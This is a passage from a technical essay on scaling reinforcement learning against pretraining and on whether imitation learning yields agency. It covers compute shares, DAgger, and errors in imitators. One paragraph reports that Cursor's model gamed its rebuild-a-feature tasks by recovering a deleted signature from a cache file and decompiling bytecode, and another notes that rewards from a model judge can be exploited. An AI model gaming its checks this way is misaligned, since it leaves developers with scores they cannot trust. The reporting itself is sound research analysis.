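Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agreed with Ord that more inference is often a cheaper way to improve performance on tasks a model can already do. It was more doubtful about the 10,000-fold figure, which rests on a few points from charts without numbers. OpenAI also had little reason to use RL compute efficiently when RL was a small part of its costs, and the methods have probably improved since. Epoch AI noted, for example, that ScaleRL's curve was more than twice as steep as that of GRPO, the method behind DeepSeek-R1.

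There is clearly no single rate at which RL compute improves accuracy. On the fitted curve for ScaleRL's longest run, going from 20% to 80% of the total gain took only about five times as much compute. This is not directly comparable with Ord's figure, because ScaleRL used much less compute and its curve levelled off at a pass rate of 0.645.

Epoch AI's other objection was about the cost of using the models. Ord had argued that RL improves a model largely by teaching it to make good use of longer reasoning, so users keep paying for the extra tokens. Epoch AI replied that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% accuracy on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, but the total cost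 still fell by about two thirds. Epoch AI cautioned that this trend may slow, and that cheap models trained to imitate expensive ones may do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use.

Readers who discussed Ord's essay online questioned whether RL and inference can substitute for each other on the hardest tasks, since some models never complete tasks that their successors can, however long they run. Extra RL may raise the level of performance at which more inference stops helping, and a comparison made in the steep middle of both curves would not show this. Epoch AI also accepted that RL lets models do tasks that no amount of inference had made possible before, although it agreed with Ord that the newer models often need many more tokens to do them.

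Ord had linked the shallow slope to how little information RL gets from each unit of compute. Another objection was that a constant inefficiency would not affect the slope. If RL needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining for every gain, its curve would lie four tenfold steps to the right on a logarithmic axis but have the same slope. The slope would be shallower only if RL became less efficient as training went on.

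If answers get longer during training, that could have this effect. When the length of an answer grows in proportion to the number of updates N, the total compute grows as N². A developer who uses 100 times as much compute then gets only 10 times as many updates, which makes the curve half as steep. If this is the cause, developers could address it by limiting the length of answers. A shortage of good tasks could also flatten the curve, and developers can create more of them at a cost.

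Ord's general point still holds despite these objections. RL was cheap to scale while it was a small part of the budget, but it is no longer cheap. His factor of 10,000 is much less certain and probably doesn't describe current methods.

### How to divide a training budget

A developer who trains a model from scratch has to divide compute between pretraining and RL. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* studied this division in chess, where experiments take little compute. Its models first learned to predict human players' moves and then improved through RL with verifiable rewards. Longer pretraining consistently improved the models' chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts. A developer who shortens pretraining to leave more compute for RL may therefore get a model that solves fewer problems, even with many attempts at each.

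*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) models how best to divide a compute budget between pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and RL. In this model, the best share for RL rises with the total budget at first and then falls, because RL reaches a plateau that supervised training can overcome. Errors in the demonstrations make supervised training less effective, so RL is more useful where good demonstrations are scarce. Better pretraining also increases the share of the remaining budget that should go to RL, though pretraining still gets the largest share overall.

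*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* finds that the best model size for RL grows as a power law in the compute available. A developer with a much larger RL budget should therefore use some of it to train a bigger model, which would also need pretraining. None of these results supports replacing pretraining with RL.

### What developers have spent

RL's share of the compute has risen quickly from almost nothing. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.664 million GPU-hours for pretraining, 119,000 for extending the length of text the model could handle, and 5,000, or 0.2% of the total, for all later training. That last figure leaves out some of the RL behind the model, because DeepSeek-V3 learned to reason during this stage by imitating models from the R1 series, and the 5,000 hours don't include training those models.

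DeepSeek spent about 100,000 GPU-hours on RL for R1-Zero, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of the pretraining compute. They also note that OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and that xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. According to Ord, xAI showed a chart at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 in which the model's RL compute was about equal to its pretraining compute.

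*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a post-training budget of more than 10% of the cost of pretraining. Post-training is all training after pretraining, so this budget covers some supervised training as well as RL. DeepSeek argued that developers of open models had spent too little on post-training, and that this limited their models on hard tasks. It created more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts for training agents, and reported that the resulting model performed about as well as GPT-5.

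Developers use different units, which makes these shares hard to compare. R1-Zero's 3.75% is a share of GPU-hours. At the chip efficiencies that Denain and Wu assumed, R1-Zero's RL took about 1.6% as many operations as pretraining. If Grok 4's chart counted operations, its equal bars for RL and pretraining would mean that RL took about 70% of the chip time.

The figures also leave out experiments. Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, and, over slightly later periods, for 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. RL may need more trial and error than pretraining. *Olmo 3* (2025), on an open model with 32 billion parameters, reports that the team ran each post-training stage several times because RL theory was not developed enough to predict good settings. Post-training, including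 supervised training, took about nine days, and pretraining still used most of the GPU-hours.

DeepSeek has changed its training process in a way that makes RL's share harder to define. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company pretrained the larger of its two V4 models on 33 trillion tokens, then used supervised training and RL to create separate specialists in subjects such as mathematics and programming. It then trained one final model to imitate more than ten of these specialists. This imitation stage replaced the RL that DeepSeek-V3.2 had used to combine skills. RL's share of the final model's training is therefore small, but it is much larger if the specialists' training is included.

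Developers who make their own base models have not given up on scaling pretraining. In September 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) announced plans to scale up architecture, pretraining and post-training together, and the K2 Team's largest model, from November, still used most of its compute for pretraining.

### Cursor's much larger shares

The highest published shares come from Cursor, which builds its programming models on existing base models. *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that Cursor scaled RL 20 times further than for Composer 1, using the same pretrained model, and that post-training took more compute than pretraining the base model had. Cursor found that scores on its internal programming test kept rising, most of all on difficult tasks.

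For Composer 2, Cursor switched to Kimi K2.5, a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot confirmed this in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), which said Cursor had added continued pretraining and "high-compute RL training". Synopticon Research, a research website, reports that Cursor's Aman Sanger called these two stages together a fourfold scale-up. Continued pretraining and RL would then have jointly used 75% of the total compute if that total was four times the original pretraining compute, or 80% if the two stages alone used four times the original amount.

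The same problem affects the widely repeated figure of 85% for Composer 2.5, which Cursor released in May 2026. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) describes the 85% as compute for Cursor's own post-training and RL. Creeta, in *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend*, says Cursor's chart labels it as additional Composer training and RL. Creeta's broader description is probably right, because Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* discusses the optimiser used for continued pretraining. RL's share is therefore at most 85% and could be much lower.

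A high share can also mean that the base model took little compute to train. If Cursor's further training took 85% of the total compute, it used 5.7 times as much as the base model's training. If the base model had taken ten times as much compute, the same further training would have been only 36% of the total.

### What this says about competitiveness

Cursor's spending is good evidence that additional RL can be worth its cost. The company competes with much larger developers and could have spent the money on other things, but after already doing a lot of RL for Composer 1, it did 20 times more. Cursor also reported that Composer 2 scored about as well as the best models on public programming tests. Large amounts of RL did not stop a smaller company from keeping up, at least in programming.

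Spending is weaker evidence where RL was a small part of the compute budget. When RL took 1% of the compute, a developer could increase it tenfold without much risk, even if it expected little in return. Grok 4 and Composer 1.5 are more informative because their developers used about as much compute for RL as had gone into pretraining, or more.

Cursor could treat the base model as already paid for, so even these cases do not show that RL is cheaper than language modelling. A team starting from scratch would also have to pay for pretraining, which, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, supplies the plausible solutions that RL selects and improves.

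Cursor has since decided to pay for pretraining, and is working with SpaceXAI to train a much larger model from scratch with ten times as much total compute. Despite its success with RL, it evidently still saw a need for a better base model.

The evidence also comes mostly from tasks with automatic checks. Even with such tasks, more RL compute created a need for more of them. As Composer 2.5 improved, it began to solve most of its training problems, so Cursor selected and created harder ones during the run. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2. For some of them, it deleted a feature from a working program, asked the model to rebuild it, and used the program's tests as the reward.

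The model found ways around some of these tasks. In one case it recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor used AI monitoring tools to find such cases. The compute shares do not include the work of creating tasks and checking rewards.

Developers are trying to extend RL to tasks whose results no program can check. For such tasks, DeepSeek-V4's developers wrote scoring guides and had the model itself judge the answers, while also using RL to improve its judgement. They reported that this needed only a small set of human annotations. This makes rewards cheaper to produce, but the gains from RL then depend on how good the judge is. A model can earn more reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes without getting better at the task, so the curves from mathematics may be a poor guide to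 the gains from more compute on these tasks.

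## Getting agency by imitating agents

RL produces agents through practice, and the developer pays for every attempt. Hubinger's alternative was to train a model to imitate an actor that already has agency. This could fail if the model learns what agents write and do without learning to reach their goals, or if its imitation looks accurate on recordings but becomes inaccurate once it chooses its own actions.

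### What counts as agency

Agency means pursuing a goal over many steps, choosing actions for their effects and adjusting to the results. A chess program has agency within its game because it chooses moves for the positions they lead to, and if the opponent plays an unexpected move, it searches for another way to win. This definition does not require consciousness or the ability to pursue goals in other domains. A program that only recited a memorised opening might make the same first ten moves as a grandmaster, but it would not have agency, because it could not adjust if the opponent departed from that opening.

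A chatbot that answers a single question does not show agency, even if the answer is an excellent business plan, because it never observes the plan's results. A long answer in which the model goes back to correct a mistake in its working is a borderline case, because the model adjusts to what it has written but gets no feedback from outside the text.

A coding agent meets every part of the definition if it edits a program, sees a test fail, works out why and tries a different edit. But the transcript alone can be misleading, because programmers often write that they will check the import path when a test fails, and a model could learn to write this after every failed test, whatever the cause.

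A tester can check whether a model pursues the goal or only reproduces the words by changing the circumstances, for instance by removing the library that the usual fix relies on. A model that pursues the goal will look for another fix, while one that has learned only the words will keep trying the usual one. A model has more agency in this sense the further the circumstances can depart from its training data before it stops reaching the goal.

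### Why predicting text involves modelling its authors

The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning. A developer records a demonstrator's actions and trains a network to predict each one from the situation in which the demonstrator took it:

L(θ) = − Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ)

Here sₜ is the situation at step t and aₜ is the demonstrator's action. This is the cross-entropy loss of language modelling, with actions in place of tokens and situations in place of the preceding text. Pretraining on human writing is therefore a kind of behaviour cloning, with the writers as demonstrators.

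Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that modelling writers' minds helps a network predict the text they write. He uses a standard account of agency, in which an agent has beliefs about the world and desires about how it should be, forms intentions from both, and acts on them. A document shows only the action, which is the words the writer produced. But if a text begins by arguing that rutabagas are sentient, predicting the next sentence well requires estimating what else such an author believes.

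Andreas tested the idea on 10,000 short artificial documents by three types of author. The first type believed one set of statements, the second believed a different set, and the third believed both, including the statements that contradicted each other. Nothing in the documents identified the author, yet a network trained to predict their text learned to represent the author's type. A simple classifier could identify the type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set that state to the average for the first type, the network produced that type's statements 89% of the time.

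He also collected evidence from networks trained on real text. Radford and colleagues had trained one on 82 million Amazon reviews. A single neuron in it indicated with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive, and fixing that neuron at a high or low value changed the tone of the reviews the network wrote. Lin and colleagues gave a model questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. It answered about 38% truthfully with an ordinary prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and below 20% when the prompt was full of conspiracy theories.

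Andreas argued that a suitable context can make a language model act like a particular agent. He did not conclude that the model is itself an agent, since its apparent beliefs change from one document to the next. The features in his examples are also simple, such as a reviewer's opinion of a product. A model might predict what a determined person would write next without being able to do what that person could do.

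### Learning to experiment from recordings

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) put imitators in situations their demonstrator had never faced. Each episode had five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed between episodes. An expert program first set each variable in turn to see which others changed. It was then given the goal of maximising one of the variables, and chose the best variable to change. A network learned from recordings of this expert by behaviour cloning alone. In all the recordings, D had no effect on E, even indirectly.

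In the test, D was the strongest influence on E and the network chose its own actions. It ran the experiments, found the new link and used it, earning close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the optimal strategy better than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value so far. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered, and the network learned to test exactly those five, even in combinations that never appeared in the recordings.

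This is a modest form of agency by the definition above, and the network acquired it without reward or practice. The network also had to reach a goal by a route that no demonstration contained, which is a kind of evidence that Andreas's examples lack.

Lampinen and colleagues then tried Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained only to predict text. It had to find out by experiment whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. The prompt contained four worked examples, in which the answer was always one of the same two features. The model could solve new puzzles in which the answer was the third feature, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

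These were small worlds with few possible experiments, and the network in the first test had an unlimited supply of fresh recordings. Lampinen and colleagues expected active training to produce more robust strategies. They also stressed that the recordings showed an expert's interventions and their results, which are more informative than passive observation. Human writing contains similar material, such as scientific papers and accounts of how someone fixed a bug.

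### Prompted models that act in a loop

Language models could use this ability to act before developers trained them to act with RL. *ReAct*, a method from 2022, begins with a prompt containing a few solved tasks, written as alternating thoughts, actions and observations. The model writes the next thought and action, a program carries out the action and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there.

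*ReAct* (2022) reports a 71% success rate in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. The rate was 45% when the examples contained actions without thoughts. An older system, BUTLER, reached 37% after imitating 100,000 expert demonstrations of each type of task. ReAct completed 40% of tasks in a simulated online shop.

The 71% result came from PaLM-540B, according to *Towards Autonomous Agents* (2024), and that model had been trained only to predict text. General writing plus a few examples therefore helped it more than a very large set of narrow demonstrations helped BUTLER. Further training did help in other cases. *Towards Autonomous Agents* tested eight small open models in the same environment, and the best was an instruction-tuned Gemma 2, which beat its base model.

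*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the success of ReAct prompting mainly to how closely the solved examples resembled the task. It found that small changes to the examples, such as replacing words with synonyms, affected performance. Models like PaLM could pursue a goal over many steps, but changes in circumstances easily disrupted their performance.

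### How small errors compound

A model trained to imitate an expert learns from recordings of situations that the expert reached. When the model acts on its own, its mistakes can lead it to situations that the recordings don't cover, where it may keep making mistakes.

Let ε be the clone's average error rate per step on the expert's path, and T the number of steps in the task. The chance that the clone leaves the path at some point is at most the sum of the error rates at all the steps, which is Tε. Once it has left, it can get at most T steps wrong. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most:

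Tε × T = εT²

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, this gives 10 mistakes. If errors did not compound, each would affect only its own step, and we would expect Tε = 0.1 mistakes. The figure of 10 is a worst case in which all the risk of a first mistake falls on the first step, so the clone has a 10% chance of going wrong immediately and getting all 100 steps wrong. If the error rate is the same at every step, the expected number is about 5, because a first mistake comes halfway through on average.

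Ross and Bagnell proved this bound in 2010. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell demonstrated the problem in video games in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). They trained a program to steer a racing kart by imitating a human driver, and it kept falling off the track however many laps of data they added. The human's laps were all similar and rarely showed how to recover from a bad position. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The program trained to imitate it often got stuck against an obstacle and stayed there, because its training data had no examples of getting unstuck.

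Their remedy was an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recording.
2. The learner performs the task itself.
3. The expert labels each situation the learner reached with the action the expert would have taken there.
4. The learner trains again on all the data collected so far, and the process returns to step 2.

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes this as behaviour cloning with an interactive loop for collecting data. Each round added one lap of about 1,000 images. The kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds, and never did after fifteen.

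The bound for DAgger is roughly uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert could always recover within three steps, u would be 3 and the expected cost in the example would be 0.3. If a single mistake can ruin the whole task, u can be as large as T and DAgger's advantage disappears.

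DAgger needs no reward, but it needs on-policy data and an expert available throughout training. For a long software project, that expert would have to read the agent's half-finished work and say what to do next at every step. A batch of 768 attempts with 100 steps each would require 76,800 such decisions. This is hardly practical with human experts, although a stronger model could replace them.

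### When the length of the task stops mattering

Ross and Bagnell's bound treats the error rate per step as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, asked how many demonstrations a clone needs, and found that under certain conditions the number does not depend on T at all. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, they proved that:

J(expert) − J(clone) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π| / δ) / n

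J is the expected total reward, R is the largest possible total reward, n is the number of demonstrations, and |Π| is the number of policies the clone could have learned. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ, and T does not appear in it.

Training on demonstrations with the cross-entropy loss limits the chance that the clone departs from the expert even once during a task. If 1,000 demonstrations reduce that chance to 1%, the clone fails at most one percentage point more often than the expert, whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000. The longer task requires a lower error rate per step, and the learner achieves it because each demonstration contains more decisions that can rule out wrong policies.

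Foster and colleagues tested this on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game Beamrider, using experts trained with RL. The gap between the clone and the expert did not grow as the episodes got longer. A simple language task, in which the model had to close brackets in the right order, gave a similar but less clear-cut result.

The theorem requires the same network to handle every step, as it does in language models. It also requires that the total reward not grow with the length of the task, as when there is a single reward for success. If each step has its own reward, the number of demonstrations needed can grow in proportion to T, and if the expert also acts partly at random, it can grow as T². The network must also be able to represent the expert's policy exactly. If it can't, some error may remain however much data there is, and the reward lost to that error can grow with T.

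The last condition explains why DAgger helped so much in the video games. Ross and colleagues used simple linear controllers that could not have reproduced their experts' policies. The kart's controller worked from an image of 25 by 19 pixels, and the Mario expert was a planner that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future. Foster and colleagues gave each clone the same architecture as its expert, so their clones did not have this limitation.

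Foster and colleagues also describe cases where DAgger has an advantage unrelated to length. An expert may take a complicated action at one step even though a mistake there is easy to correct at the next. A clone that learns from recordings has to master the complicated action, whereas one trained with DAgger can get it wrong and learn the correction.

Language models that imitate people meet some of these conditions but not all. The network is large and is trained with the right loss, and the reward for a finished task is often a single pass or fail. But people act on memories, conversations and things they see that never enter the text, and no network can exactly reproduce choices that depend on information it does not receive.

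### Mistaking its own actions for evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that hidden information does more harm than just making the expert hard to predict. In its simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. In the recordings that the model learns from, the expert opens each box half the time and always finds a prize.

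The model predicts the expert perfectly. It gives each box a probability of one half before the expert chooses, and predicts the prize with certainty afterwards, because the expert's choice reveals where the prize is. When the model makes the choice itself, it picks a box at random. The true probability is still one half, but the model predicts the prize with certainty because it treats its own guess as if it came from someone who knew the answer.

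The error can also stop a model from learning by trial and error. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knew which was best and chose it 60% of the time, choosing each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the imitator starts by trying machine 3 and wins nothing. Bayes' rule gives the probability that machine 3 is the best:

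| How the imitator treats its own choice | Before the attempt | After the failure |
|---|---|---|
| As a choice by the expert | 20% | 33% |
| As its own choice, made without knowledge | 20% | 8% |

In the first row, the losing attempt makes machine 3 look better, because an expert would be six times as likely to choose a machine if it was the best one, and this outweighs the evidence from the failure. An imitator that reasoned this way settled on the wrong machine in two of three simulated 20-round runs. In three other runs, the imitator learned only from the results of its choices, and each time it ended up mostly playing the best machine.

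A similar risk arises whenever a language model continues its own text. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is unsure who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". In the training data, people who named an author usually knew who it was, so once the name is in the text, the model continues as if Maxwell were known to be the author.

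*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that, on long, repetitive tasks, models make more mistakes when the text they are continuing contains their own earlier mistakes. This would make sense if, as Andreas suggests, the model estimates what kind of author it is continuing, since an author who has made several mistakes will probably make more. Asking models to check their work did not fully solve the problem. Removing older turns helped, but this is possible only when the task does not depend on them.

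*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that larger models had the same weakness, but that it disappeared when they reasoned at length before answering. This is only weak evidence for imitation, because developers usually produce this kind of reasoning with RL or by imitating models that learned it through RL.

The result about boxes and slot machines differs from Lampinen's, where imitation worked well, because the experts began with different knowledge. Lampinen's expert discovered the causes by experiment during the recording, so the recording contained the reasons for its later choices, whereas Ortega's experts knew the answer beforehand. Imitation should therefore work best on records in which people find things out as they go, such as a full debugging session, and worse on polished work by people who already knew the answer. Ortega and colleagues also note that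 the problem is small when the observations reveal most of the hidden information. This favours coding agents, which get a lot of information from tests and error messages.

More data of the same kind does not help, because the model already predicts the recordings correctly. Ortega and colleagues proposed having the model choose an action before an expert who knows the hidden facts reveals what the right action would have been. The model learns to predict the expert's choice, but its own choice goes into the history. In practice this is close to DAgger. Ortega and colleagues considered it an unsolved problem to do the same with recordings alone.

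### Planning for a less competent successor

Douglas and colleagues call the error with hidden facts auto-suggestive delusion. They also identified a second error, predictor-policy incoherence, which can arise even when the expert has no hidden information. A model that has learned from many people chooses its next action as if one of them, rather than the model, would make the later decisions.

One example is a game of three rounds in which the player chooses a diamond or a heart each time. Three diamonds always win, so choosing them is the best strategy. A player who starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever they choose later, and every other sequence loses.

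Suppose a model is trained on players who choose at random, then used to predict a winning player's first move. Players who start with a diamond win only a quarter of the time, because they usually make a wrong choice later, while those who start with a heart win half the time. Two-thirds of the winners therefore started with a heart, so a model that imitates winners is more likely to start with a heart too. Yet if it started with a diamond, it would keep choosing diamonds and win every time. It tends to avoid this better plan because the players it learned from usually failed to complete it.

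A model with this problem would be too cautious on tasks that need several good decisions in a row. For instance, it might patch a program that it could have restructured successfully, because most programmers in its data who started restructuring made things worse. A larger model or more data would not help in this case either, since the model already describes the people in its data accurately.

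Training on the model's own behaviour does help. Suppose the developer lets the model play, keeps only the games it wins, trains the model on those, and repeats the process:

| Model | Starts with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 50% | 38% |
| Imitates their winning games | 33% | 67% |
| Retrained once on its own winning games | 50% | 75% |
| Retrained twice | 67% | 83% |
| Retrained three times | 80% | 90% |

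From the second row onwards, the odds of starting with a diamond double each time, because the model now always wins games that start with a diamond and wins the others only half the time. Douglas and colleagues proved that in a game with a fixed number of steps and a reward at the end, repeating this process leads to an optimal strategy, provided the first model gives every action some probability. Karwowski (2025) extended the analysis in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* and proved that fine-tuning an imitator with online RL reduces incoherence and increases the reward.

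They also tried the repair on noughts and crosses. A small model learned from all 255,168 possible games and their results. When they asked it to play as a winner would, it scored 0.71 on average as first player against a random opponent, counting a draw as half a win. After two rounds of training on its own games, it scored 0.83. But their measure of incoherence did not fall steadily, and for the first player it ended slightly higher than it began. The theory predicts a fall only in the limit, so the experiment supports the claim about performance better than the explanation for it.

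The experiment on auto-suggestive delusion used a padlock with 15 switches. The correct setting of the first ten was always the same, while the last five changed from game to game, and only the expert knew them. After imitating the expert, the model greatly overestimated the chance that the lock would open once it had flipped the last switches. Training on its own attempts, with the unsuccessful ones labelled as failures, cut the measured delusion from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, so this training mainly corrected the model's expectations. A model that learned only from random attempts, with the same total number of training steps, succeeded 0.05% of the time, so nearly all the skill came from imitation.

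### What the repair concedes

These repairs all use on-policy data, so Hubinger's first premise still partly applies to imitation, although none of them rewards the model for success. DAgger and Ortega's method also need an expert's judgement of what to do next. The padlock repair needed only a record of whether the lock had opened, which the model learned to predict like any other token.

The card-game repair uses a reward, since the developer selects the games that the model won. *Interactions with other approaches*, a part of *Conditioning Predictive Models* by Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, treats training on selected high-reward attempts as essentially the same as an RL update. A developer who removes incoherence this way is therefore doing a simple form of RL.

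Imitation followed by fine-tuning may still need much less on-policy data than RL from scratch. Douglas and colleagues argue that imitation can teach the parts of a task that take the most data, such as the rules of a game or the grammar of a language, and that removing the delusion then takes little further training. Their padlock experiment fits the first claim, but it did not test how little fine-tuning is enough, because fine-tuning took as many training steps as imitation.

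The repair also has a safety drawback. Hubinger and colleagues warned that a model trained on its own outputs is more likely to start predicting what an AI would do, and that its predictions could become self-fulfilling. Douglas and colleagues suggested that developers might sometimes leave the two errors in place so that a powerful model stays bad at certain dangerous kinds of planning, but developers who want a capable agent have an incentive to correct them.

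## When agency still needs reinforcement learning

A network can learn some agency by imitation, and practice can correct some of imitation's typical faults, such as errors that compound over a long task. Whether advanced AI needs RL then depends on which abilities imitation cannot teach. Imitation will probably fall short when no demonstrator is good enough, when the demonstrations leave out the demonstrator's reasoning and corrections, when the model's strengths differ from the demonstrator's, or when success is easier to check than to demonstrate.

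### No demonstrator is good enough

An exact copy of a player is only as strong as the player, so imitation should not produce abilities that nobody has. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind, tested this in 2017 with two networks of the same design. One learned to predict the moves of expert human players. The other, AlphaGo Zero, was given only the rules and learned by playing against itself, starting from random moves.

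The human-trained network was better at predicting professionals' moves and at first also played better, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It also came to prefer some corner sequences that human players had not known.

AlphaGo Zero did not use the simple policy gradient. Before each move, it ran 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, using the network to suggest moves and evaluate positions. This search usually found better moves than the network's own first choice. Leaving out a small penalty on large parameters, the network then trained on the loss:

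L = (z − v)² − Σₐ qₐ log pₐ

z is the result of the game (1 for a win and −1 for a loss), and v is the network's prediction of it. For each possible move a, qₐ is the probability that the search gave it, and pₐ is the probability that the network gave it. The second term is the cross-entropy loss of imitation learning, with the search as the demonstrator. AlphaGo Zero created its own demonstrator, which improved whenever the network did. The search also provided a target at every move, so the network did not have to learn only from the result of each game.

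This method needs a simulator that shows exactly where each move leads. A Go program has one, but a negotiator can't try out 1,600 replies on the other party. The search also mattered a great deal in play. A larger AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185, but its network reached only 3,055 without looking ahead. (A gap of 200 points means that the stronger player wins about 75% of the time.)

StarCraft II, a video game with about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step, can't be searched so conveniently. DeepMind's AlphaStar first learned to predict players' actions in recorded human games. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report that it ranked above 84% of human players after this stage and above 99.8% after 44 days of RL.

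AlphaStar is weaker evidence than Go that the lack of a good demonstrator limits imitation. Some people still ranked above the final AlphaStar, so players at that level existed. The imitator may have fallen short of them for other reasons, such as errors that compounded over thousands of actions.

AlphaStar's RL also depended heavily on imitation. Vinyals and colleagues compared several versions on a single map, after less training:

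| Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| RL without human data | 149 |
| Imitation alone | 936 |
| RL starting from the imitator | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from the imitator's play | 1,400 |
| The same, with guidance from human strategies | 1,540 |

RL without human data was rated below the game's "very easy" built-in opponent, which had a rating of 418. Vinyals and colleagues explain that exploration was hard because an agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it builds aircraft, which it does not yet know how to use. Random variation is very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct steps that would make aircraft worthwhile. Human games contain examples of such strategies.

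An imitator can sometimes surpass its demonstrators even without RL. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a network to predict moves in chess games, and it sometimes played better than every player in its data. They attribute this to sampling at a low temperature, which makes the model choose its likeliest moves more often. With a temperature of τ, a move to which the model gives probability pᵢ gets the new probability:

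pᵢ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/τ)

Suppose that players in some position find the best move 60% of the time and make each of four different mistakes 10% of the time. A model that imitates them exactly also finds the best move 60% of the time. Sampled at a temperature of 0.5, it finds the best move 90% of the time, because the players mostly agree on the best move but make different mistakes.

If the players share a mistake, a low temperature makes the imitator worse. When 50% of players make the same error, 20% find the best move and 10% make each of three other errors, the same temperature cuts the imitator's chance of playing the best move from 20% to 12.5%. Lowering the temperature also can't produce a strategy that nobody in the data has used, such as AlphaGo Zero's new corner sequences. The success of imitation therefore depends more on how common the right action is in the data than on the skill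 of the best demonstrator.

### Demonstrations leave out the reasoning

A textbook solution rarely includes the approaches its author tried and abandoned, so a model that learns from finished work is rarely shown how to correct a failed approach.

Huang and colleagues tested three ways of further training a 3-billion-parameter base model on competition mathematics problems. The model solved 58.8% of the test problems before this training. Fine-tuning on human solutions reduced this to 24.0%, fine-tuning on correct solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model reduced it to 53.0%, and RL raised it to 64.6%. Huang and colleagues blame the poor result from human solutions on people leaving out intermediate steps that small models may need.

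Their programming results were less one-sided. On the first attempt, a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 7.1% of problems before further training, 19.3% after learning from human programs and 23.7% after RL. Human programs may have helped because the model only has to write the finished program, whereas in mathematics it also has to write the working that leads to the answer. But when the model had eight attempts at each problem, learning from human programs lowered its score from 60.5% to 42.1%, while RL raised it slightly, to 63.2%.

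Human and machine solutions differ in many ways besides the missing steps. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the reasoning better in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. They collected correct solutions to 20,480 mathematics problems from a reasoning model. Each began with a long passage of thinking and ended with a step-by-step summary. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter base model on the complete solutions and another on the summaries alone.

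On the AIME 2024 competition, the base model scored 14.7%. Training on the summaries raised the score to 17.0%, and training on the complete solutions, which included the thinking, raised it to 66.0%. The model trained on complete solutions also improved more at programming, from 37.5% to 55.1%, although all its training problems were mathematical.

Some of that gain may have come from learning to write more before answering, which gives the model more computation. But length alone was not enough. Early in training, the models wrote their longest answers and often scored worst, because they kept exploring unproductive ideas. Later they checked their work more and wrote less.

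Some of what the copies learned also carried over between subjects. Ren and colleagues trained another copy on reasoning about Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. It scored 41.7% on AIME, far more than the copy trained on tidy solutions to real mathematics problems. The researchers suggest that it had learned general procedures, such as checking a result and backing out of a dead end.

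Imitation can therefore teach these procedures when the data contain them. But the data in such experiments generally come from models already trained with RL. Ren and colleagues got similar results with data from DeepSeek-R1, which had learned to reason largely through RL. A developer who imitates such a model can skip much of the RL training, but someone had to do that training first. People could instead record themselves thinking aloud, although this would take much more effort than collecting existing solutions.

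### The model's strengths differ from the actor's

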